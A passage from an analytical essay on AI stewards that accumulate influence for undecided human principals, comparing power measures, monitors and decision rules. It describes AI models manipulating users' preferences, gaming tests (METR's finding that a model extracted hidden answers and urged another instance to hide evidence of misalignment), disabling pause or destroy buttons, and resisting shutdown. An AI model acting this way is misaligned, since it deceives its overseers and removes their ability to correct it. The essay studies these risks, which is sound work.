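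Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan for a small chance that it stops working or becomes corrupt. In this example, teaching becomes better once the chance that the steward will have stopped working exceeds 2/7. If the steward has a 1% chance of failing permanently each year, it passes that threshold after 34 years. Principals who expect to deliberate for decades should therefore want to learn, while those who will decide next year might reasonably rely on advice.

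Research creates a similar gap. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI could share all its findings with people and still gain more power than they do, because only the AI understands some of the findings. They consider it debatable whether this matters if people's power also grows. It matters a lot to the strategy-stealing argument, because that argument assumes humans can decide how to use the influence their AI systems gather.

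### Wants that match the holdings

The steward can also leave its holdings as they are and change what its principals want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function change in response to what an AI does. In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The first exposure has a reward of −100 because Bob doesn't want it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so an AI that maximizes Bob's reward as he experiences it will convert him.

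An AI could instead use only Bob's original preferences. That protects him in this case, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns what he wants, the AI will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define the AI's objective when preferences can change, and find that each either risks rewarding influence that people wouldn't want or makes the AI so cautious that in many settings it can do nothing.

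Suppose a steward maximizes its principals' expected chance of success, using its current estimate of how likely they are to adopt each value system. Suppose also that it could persuade them, making one value system of its choice 80% likely and the other two 10% each. After two of the three options, doing so would increase the expected chance of success.

| Option | Expected success if A, B and C are equally likely | Value system worth promoting | Expected success after persuasion |
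|---|---|---|---|
| SELL | 0.50 | A: many digital minds | 0.78 |
| HOLD | 0.60 | None | 0.60 |
| ALLY | 0.63 | C: fair institutions | 0.82 |

POWER with a fixed distribution over goals doesn't reward persuasion, because the weights stay the same even if the principals' goals change. Goal-attainment power has the same advantage as long as its goal family is fixed. But Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could become more useful by learning which goals people have and weighting those goals more heavily. If the AI also used the updated weights to score its plans, it would have a reason to influence people's goals.

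Even a steward with no such reason will influence its principals. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people form preferences partly by acting and by using tools. People often come to value something more after choosing it, especially when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain, as those of undecided principals are. If these principals live for twenty years among the computers that their steward bought, some of them may come to love computers, and nobody could easily tell whether they would have done so anyway. Since designers can't stop AI systems from affecting how people form preferences, Kanwal and Tran want them to govern that effect.

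*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives become part of its users' preferences after long interaction. Removing the direct reward for this might not prevent it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) considers an algorithm that selects content to get clicks and may get more of them by making users more emotional, and so more predictable. It warns that removing an incentive to control one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. A developer might stop rewarding a steward for changing its principals' values but still reward it for their satisfaction, which the steward can raise more easily if they want what it already has.

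### When to spend the options

Principals gather options so that they can eventually use some of them, but using an option usually lowers a measure of options. Suppose the steward has done well, and A, B and C each have a 0.9 chance of being achieved if the principals choose it. Goal-attainment power is then 1.28 bits. If the principals choose wild nature (B) and spend everything on it, B becomes certain and the other two become impossible. The score falls to 0, even though this is the steward's greatest success.

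Heitzig and Potham partly avoid this problem because their measure is low for people whose AI would never carry out their decisions, which gives the steward a reason to obey eventually. But waiting leaves the principals able to choose something else, and Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to delay irreversible actions partly for this reason. How long it waits depends on the discount factors, which someone has to choose. It seems much better for the steward to start spending because the principals decided it should than because of the score, but then their decision would have to override the score.

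### Evidence from current AI systems

No one has tested a steward that maximizes influence over decades, but AI systems already exploit the scores that people use to train and test them. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task didn't allow as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

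| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and it notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The tests show that a model's search for a high score can change an estimate by a factor of more than 20, depending on a judgement about which successes count. Because they are software tests with hidden answers, they don't show that an AI would falsify a report on its principals' influence. METR also reports that in some incidents at OpenAI, the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

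*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in small simulated worlds. Even without training on the tasks, leading models got high visible rewards but did worse on hidden safety objectives that the rewards didn't count. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task, so a good result on a hidden objective wasn't always evidence that a model was safe.

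*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, offers the hypothesis that such failures occur because developers compress complicated human values into a simple proxy, and powerful optimization then finds cases where the proxy is a poor guide. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model well. A measure of influence compresses at least as much, since it reduces everything people might want to one number.

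### What the remedies cost

A group that restrains itself loses its share of resources to a rival that doesn't. Suppose humans start with 99% of all resources and a rival with 1%. The rival's resources grow by 10% a year, while safeguards slow the humans' growth to 5%. The humans still have 98.4% after ten years, but about 91% after fifty and slightly less than half after a century. Principals who can decide within a decade can therefore take many precautions that would be disastrous if kept up for a century.

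One precaution is to maximize the measure only softly, which Heitzig and Potham suggested in 2025 might be safer than direct utility-based objectives. In their 2026 version, the AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power, in bits, that it expects to follow. At β = 0 the AI chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action. They recommend setting β to balance the risk of choosing actions that the measure correctly scores as bad against the risk of choosing actions that only seem good.

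It is difficult to set β low enough to guard against scoring errors but high enough to favor better plans. Suppose the steward has 1,000 ordinary plans that score about 0 bits and one harmful plan that mistakenly scores 10 bits. At β = 1, it would choose the harmful plan about half the time. At β = 0.5, the risk falls to 3%, but the steward is then only 1.4 times as likely to choose a plan that really adds one bit as a plan that adds none. Soft maximization is useful when errors in the score are about as small as the real differences between plans. Against a large error, it protects people mainly by making the steward less selective, and a rival that always takes its best plan will gain an advantage.

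A cap on the score can work better if someone knows where to put it. In Neth's example, a world starts with 3 of happiness, 3 of beauty and some unused resources. An optimizer can raise happiness to about 3.6 before beauty has to fall, and stopping there would give a total of 6.6, almost the best possible. But if the world started with 2 of each, happiness could rise to 4 before beauty had to fall, so the right cap depends on where the world starts. A steward that stops at a fixed amount of money or bits also lets its rival catch up, and its principals may discover too late that the cap was lower than they needed.

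Neth considers stopping whenever things get worse, which requires only knowing whether things are getting better or worse. This could help with a policy whose effects people notice quickly. But undecided principals may disagree about what counts as worse, and the loss of a forest's last seed trees might not become obvious for decades.

Penalties on side effects have a clearer theoretical justification. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds constant every attribute missing from the proxy, and the proxy reflects what the person wants at those fixed values, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the robot would have to protect things that nobody has listed. A steward following this rule couldn't sell even a small part of the forest to buy chips, though a rival could sell all of its own forest.

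Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider updating the proxy as the world changes. At each step, the person includes in the proxy the attributes that would currently add most value for the resources they use. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to update the proxy in time. Without the assumption about waste, the only way to guarantee that value never falls is to switch the robot off immediately. The method also requires knowing how much each attribute matters now, which undecided principals don't know. A rival can also exploit the robot's slow movement.

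In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict how training can change a model instead of changing its score. They keep each update within a set of directions taken from a clean reference. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, this delayed the use of shortcuts and preserved more of the model's performance. The result is encouraging for tasks where researchers can recognize a clean solution. To apply the method to gathering influence, someone would first have to decide what clean training looked like. A developer that skipped the restriction could also explore more strategies.

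Using several measures at once makes some errors easier to catch, but the measures may all miss the same thing. Market value, the number of chips and empowerment based on computer setups all rank SELL first, so requiring all three to agree wouldn't save the forest, but adding a measure of forest cover would. If the steward must also keep each added measure from falling, however, it will have to reject more and more trades that a rival can accept.

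### A monitor instead of a target

People could also keep the measure but stop the steward from maximizing it. Heitzig and Potham mention using human power as a constraint, so that an AI pursues some other task but takes only actions that don't reduce people's power in the long run. They warn that such a constraint can be impossible to satisfy. The constraint also leaves some reason to manipulate the inputs. If the minimum is HOLD's score, the constraint rules out SELL when the goal family is A, B and C, but allows SELL if someone splits A into two variants.

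A pure monitor goes further, because the steward gets no reward for the reading. Independent assessors could estimate the chances for A, B and C each year and pause the steward if any of them fell sharply. The assessors would need their own information, since the steward could otherwise influence the reading through its reports. They would also have to look at how the steward achieved its results. METR discovered how unreliable its estimates were only because it looked for cheating instead of just recording whether the model passed each task.

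The same distinction applies to the people who run the steward. If they dismiss its engineers whenever the reading falls, the engineers will start to optimize the reading, and the monitor will become a target again. Inspections also take time. If a steward that normally grows by 10% a year pauses for one month each year, it loses less than one percentage point of annual growth, a small loss compared with growing at the cautious rate in the earlier example. But a rival could time an attack or a purchase for that month.

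Monitoring works only if people can act on what they find. Heitzig and Potham analysed whether an AI that maximizes their measure would leave people able to pause or destroy it. In one example, people have 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI did best by disabling the destroy button unless destruction was very unlikely. It left the pause button working only if it expected people to press it less than about one time in eleven. A steward with these incentives would accept occasional inspections but have a reason to disable the pause button if assessors kept finding problems.

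## Acting without a single measure

A steward has to choose what to do between inspections, even if its assessors are honest and the pause button works. It might be able to do this without a neutral measure. People look after children and absent friends without calculating anyone's total power. They usually guess what the person would want, and ask when they can.

### Translating a plan for paperclips

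Christiano's own proposal is a version of this. His steward would use what unaligned AIs know about which resources are helpful, and would also serve its principals' short-term preferences on reflection. By "short-term" he means preferences about the near future, and his usual examples are control, knowledge and acquiring resources. "On reflection" means what the principals would want if they thought carefully. One commenter worried that such a steward would feed people junk food. Christiano answered that he ranks near-term events largely by their consequences, including distant ones.

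Undecided principals can have firm preferences of this kind. Someone who doesn't know whether they will want digital minds or an old forest may still be sure they want to stay in control of the steward.

Wei Dai doubted that this steward could match a rival's planning. He pointed out that an unaligned AI looks for a plan that achieves a specific goal, such as making paperclips, rather than trying to acquire influence. The steward has no such goal, so it can't literally run the same procedure. Christiano replied that the strategy-stealing assumption amounts to the claim that such a plan can be translated into one for flexible influence.

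Dai asked whether the steward would plan for the rival's goal and then translate the result, or plan for flexible influence from the start. Christiano chose the second. The steward would look for a strategy good for the user. Even if it understood nothing about the user, its strategy should do no worse than one that is useful for a variety of long-term goals.

Dai found the phrase "good for the user" puzzling, because Christiano had warned elsewhere against AI systems that estimate a person's values and then choose the behaviour that best fits those values. Christiano still thought that was much worse than doing what the person wants, which could mean getting into a good position and asking them later. He explained that a strategy was good for the user if it pursued the kinds of resources the user thought valuable, without downsides the user would consider serious.

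But a user might overlook a valuable resource, such as a strategic location, a reputation or a technology that takes decades to develop. Christiano answered that if the user expects other agents' resources to prove more useful, the user would rate the steward more highly for gathering the same resources. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. He might know that his opponent was taking better positions and still be unable to do anything about it, unless he let an AI choose all his moves, playing to win and ignoring his ideas about how to do so.

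A steward has a harder task than Dai's chess player. A chess program can learn what a position is worth from how often it leads to a win, but nobody can test the worth of a port or a reputation that way until the principals know what they want. Watching other agents helps if their goals differ widely. When a paperclip maximizer, a government and a charity all want the same port, it is probably useful for many purposes. If they all ignore a forest, that is much weaker evidence that the principals won't need it.

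Christiano's fallback is a strategy useful for a variety of goals. This is close to maximizing POWER, so it needs a list of weighted goals. The steward would need that list less often under his proposal, because it would use the principals' own judgement wherever they have one.

Even the preference to stay in control is open to interpretation. Dai observed that a steward might resist its principals' attempt to switch it off if it thought they would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano agreed that "control" here means control as people would understand it on reflection. He added that it may be safer to make an AI accept correction in all cases, even when people wouldn't prefer that on reflection.

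### Deferring on the final use

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, later made a related argument in a debate about gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could lose influence step by step as AI systems replace them. He imagined two AI companies. One only wants AI systems descended from its own to have power, and the other wants its human members to control as many resources as possible. Either may be up to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely.

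Greenblatt argued that if the second company has solved alignment, its AI can seek power in exactly the same way as the first company's AI while letting people decide what the resources are eventually used for. It also has to keep those people alive, but feeding everyone in the world costs only about 1% of economic output today. If only one company can win, the second still wins almost half the time.

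The odds are worse if alignment is unsolved. Suppose the second company delays for a month to work on alignment and has a 50% chance of success. It then finishes first only if it began more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6, so its chance of winning with an aligned AI is 1/6. Most of the loss comes from the difficulty of alignment, and none comes from the humans being undecided.

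A critic replied that food is a low standard, and that investors would prefer a company with no human staff to pay. Greenblatt accepted that most people might lose their jobs. He thought the disagreement depended on whether safety requires giving up resources once or forever. A group that grows by 9% a year instead of 10% will, after eleven or twelve years, be about as far behind as if it had given up a tenth of its resources once, and it will keep falling further behind.

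The argument makes it plausible that deferring on final use loses little. But it takes the amount of resources under human control as given, which is easy in a contest with a single winner because both companies can agree on who won. If the second company's AI had cut down the world's old forests while winning, its humans could only decide what to do with what remained.

### Forecasting what the principals will conclude

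A steward could also give up on neutrality and publish a forecast. It would estimate how likely its principals are to end up with each value system, and choose the option with the highest expected chance of success. In the running example, this gives simple thresholds:

- SELL is best if A has a probability above 50% and leads B by more than 25 percentage points.
- ALLY is best if C has a probability above 25% and A is below 50%.
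- HOLD is best if C is below 25% and A leads B by less than 25 points.

People can debate whether wild nature deserves a 30% chance much more easily than they can debate the hidden assumptions of an index. The principals can also see how wrong the forecast would have to be to change the choice.

Someone still has to set the weights. The steward may be the best forecaster, but it could favor forecasts that justify its existing plans. The principals know themselves, but perhaps not how twenty years of argument will change their views. Independent forecasters could study how similar people have changed their minds. It seems sensible for the independent forecasters to make the forecast and for the principals to approve it, with the steward supplying evidence to both.

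They also have to specify what they are forecasting, because principals who spend twenty years talking only to each other may reach different conclusions from those who travel and argue with strangers. Christiano treats an idealized process of reflection as the best available guide to what someone actually wants, but he acknowledges that any particular process could fail. His reflective self might, for example, be selfish and opposed to his present values. Dai adds that an AI could learn the wrong way to reflect, or start from a mistaken picture of the person's mind.

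The forecast should change as evidence comes in. Suppose A, B and C start with equal weights, and a panel of people much like the principals deliberates for a year. If the panel's conclusion is three times as likely when the principals are heading for A as when they are heading for B or C, the weights become 60%, 20% and 20%. SELL, which ranked last under equal weights, then ranks first with an expected chance of 0.66, ahead of HOLD with 0.60 and ALLY with 0.58. The steward's overseers could score each plan with the weights that applied before the plan began, to avoid rewarding the steward for manipulating its principals.

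Probabilities aren't enough, because the steward also has to compare a success for A with a success for B. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) discusses the same difficulty for someone unsure which moral theory is true. One way to get a common unit is to score each theory's best available option 1 and its worst 0. With equal weights, this gives ALLY 0.60, HOLD 0.50 and SELL 0.33.

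But the ranges depend on which options are available. Suppose someone proposes a useless plan with chances of 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C. Every existing option dominates it, but it widens C's range, which lowers the importance of C's preference for ALLY over HOLD. HOLD now scores 0.64 and overtakes ALLY, which stays at 0.60. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only among options that no other option dominates, which would remove the useless plan's effect.

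### Rules for disagreement

Some rules aim for a result that is not too bad under any value system. The worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest chance under any value system is highest. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one available for a given value system. For example, if the steward chose SELL and the principals ended up with B, they would have a 0.1 chance instead of the 0.6 that HOLD would have given them, a regret of 0.5.

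The Nash product comes from bargaining theory. To use it, we treat the value systems as parties to a negotiation. The disagreement point is what each party gets if talks fail. For each option, we multiply together the parties' gains over that point, then choose the option with the largest product.

| Rule | SELL | HOLD | ALLY | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of success | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 | ALLY |
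| Lowest chance of success | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | HOLD |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | HOLD |
| Nash product, if disagreement leaves everyone with 0 | 0.045 | 0.216 | 0.225 | ALLY |
| Nash product, if disagreement leaves A, B and C with 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | HOLD |

None of these rules chooses SELL, so a steward could reject it without deciding which rule was right. But that agreement depends on the scales. If we scored success at A from 0 to 2, minimax regret would choose SELL, because passing up the best option for A would cause twice as much regret. If we scored success at C from 0 to 0.5, the worst-case rule would choose ALLY.

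Regret also depends on which other plans are available. Adding a plan that made C certain and A and B impossible would raise HOLD's largest regret to 0.4, level with ALLY's. This would happen even though the rule would never pick the new plan, because its regret would be 0.9.

Both rules ignore probabilities, so splitting A into three variants doesn't change their results, whereas it put SELL first under POWER. But ignoring probabilities also means that a value system with a one in a million chance of being the right one can decide the outcome on its own.

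The Nash product needs no common scale. Doubling A's scores doubles all three products and leaves their order unchanged. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also include probabilities by raising each theory's gain to the power of that theory's probability. Splitting A into variants then makes no difference if the variants divide A's probability among them.

However, the rule needs a disagreement point, and the table shows that changing this point can change the choice. In an ordinary negotiation, the disagreement point is roughly what would happen without a deal. A steward's possible principals aren't really negotiating, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider, as one candidate, picking a value system at random and taking the option it ranks highest. In the example, no option or lottery over the options is better than this random choice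 according to one value system without being worse according to another, so the steward would have to draw lots among SELL, HOLD and ALLY.

The Nash product also implies an attitude to risk. Maximizing it is equivalent to maximizing the expected logarithm of the gain, so it treats chances of success much as the Kelly rule treats wealth. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this form of caution dubious. If someone is torn between two charities, the rule can rank tossing a coin for the whole donation as highly as splitting the money, and they doubt that people who like splitting would agree.

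A bigger practical problem for a steward is that the result can depend on how it groups its decisions. Suppose it must decide whether to build a data centre and whether to sell a forest. Holders of A strongly want the data centre and slightly prefer to sell the forest. Holders of B strongly want to keep the forest and slightly prefer not to build. If the steward takes the decisions together, maximising the Nash product leads it to build and keep the forest. If it takes them separately, with A and B equally probable and each side's worst result as the disagreement point, it tosses a coin for each. It then has a one in four chance of selling the forest without building anything, which both sides dislike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt construct an example with this structure, and tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of the expected-value approach.

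### Giving each value system a share

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) propose a more concrete disagreement point. Each moral theory gets a share of the person's resources in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. If bargaining between the theories fails, the person spends each share as that theory recommends.

Their example of a successful deal is a donor torn equally between two moral theories, one favoring more births and the other fewer. If each theory controlled half the money, half would go to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both theories also place some value on bed nets against malaria. On each theory, the split is worth 0 and giving everything to bed nets is worth 3, so the deal is to fund only the nets.

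A steward could give each of three equally likely value systems a third of every asset, so nobody would need prices to decide what counts as a third of its total holdings. Representatives of A could then trade their part of the forest to representatives of B for chips. If all representatives acted in the interests of their own value systems, none would accept a trade that left their value system worse off than the original division did.

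Many holdings don't divide well. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flood that threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. A rescuer who divides a supply of bricks between the two shafts saves none of the animals. A third of a forest may be too small for its wolves, and a steward can't offer an ally a third of its trust. In such cases the representatives would have to bargain over whole plans, and the steward would need another disagreement point.

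Undecided principals also have a reason not to divide everything between A and B, since they will end up with only one value system. If A turns out to be right, the share reserved for B helps nobody unless B's representatives kept it in a form the principals can still use.

### When to ask

A steward could avoid many of these choices by acting on its own when one option dominates and consulting the principals when none does. For example, it would insure the forest on better terms without asking, but would ask before selling it.

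The principals can answer questions about trade-offs before they know their final values. The steward might ask whether they would let their chance of attaining B fall from 0.6 to 0.1 in order to raise their chance of attaining A from 0.6 to 0.9. If they refuse SELL on these terms and prefer ALLY to HOLD, the steward can choose ALLY without knowing whether they refused because they think A unlikely or because they would value success at A less.

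How long the steward should wait for an answer depends on how much delay lowers its chance of success. Suppose A, B and C are equally likely and the steward keeps its present holdings while the principals think. If it knew the right value system before choosing, its average chance of success would be 0.80. The best it can do now is 0.63. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as it reduces the final chances by less than about 21%. If competition cuts them by 2% a year, the principals have between eleven and twelve years to decide, and at 10% a year they have a little over two.

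A steward that makes thousands of trades a day would have to ask about policies, such as whether it may sell old forests at all, instead of individual trades. Consulting people takes time and also exposes the steward to their mistakes. Dai argued that humans will make all kinds of mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, and that an AI which respects those mistakes will lose ground to one that plans for its goal directly. A steward can reduce this disadvantage by asking about ends rather than tactics, because principals are better placed to say whether they would miss a forest than which port to buy.

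Competition may also be less severe than assumed in these figures. Christiano thinks a large majority could stop a minority from doing something harmful without having to match its every move. A commenter objected that a small group might strike before anyone else knew it existed. The humans in Christiano's example could probably gain time to think if they noticed the threat early, but having 99% of the resources wouldn't guarantee that.

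### When early answers settle the matter

Christiano describes the broader aim as separating deliberation from competition. One way would be to pause competition until people have decided what they want, but that could mean halting military conflict and even economic growth that gave someone an advantage. The alternative is for AI systems to compete while the people they serve think in peace.

Asking the principals about trade-offs partly undoes this separation. If a rival makes an offer for the forest that expires on Friday, the principals have to form a view about forests by then. The rival has influenced what they think about and how long they have to think, even if the steward describes the offer honestly.

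Competition can also change what the principals are willing to agree to. In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob would gladly promise to treat each other fairly while neither knows who will end up with more power. If they deliberate slowly while their AI systems compete quickly, one of them may be far ahead before they agree on anything, and that person has less reason to make the promise. To avoid this, they could make a minimal agreement early, such as to divide the resources later according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing who won.

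Small decisions can also add up. Suppose the steward sells the forest in five lots. Each sale raises the chance for A by 0.06 and lowers it for B by 0.1 and for C by 0.02. Principals who lean toward A in their first years might approve each sale as a modest, provisional step. After the fifth, they have reached SELL without agreeing to it as a whole.

The steward could attach an expiry date to every answer and set a floor that no series of provisional answers can breach. If the floor were a 0.5 chance of success for each value system, the principals could sell one lot or choose ALLY, but they would have to make a final decision before selling a second lot. Setting the floor is a value judgement. If A turns out to be right and the buyer has gone by the time the principals are sure, they will have a 0.66 chance of success because of the floor, instead of 0.9.
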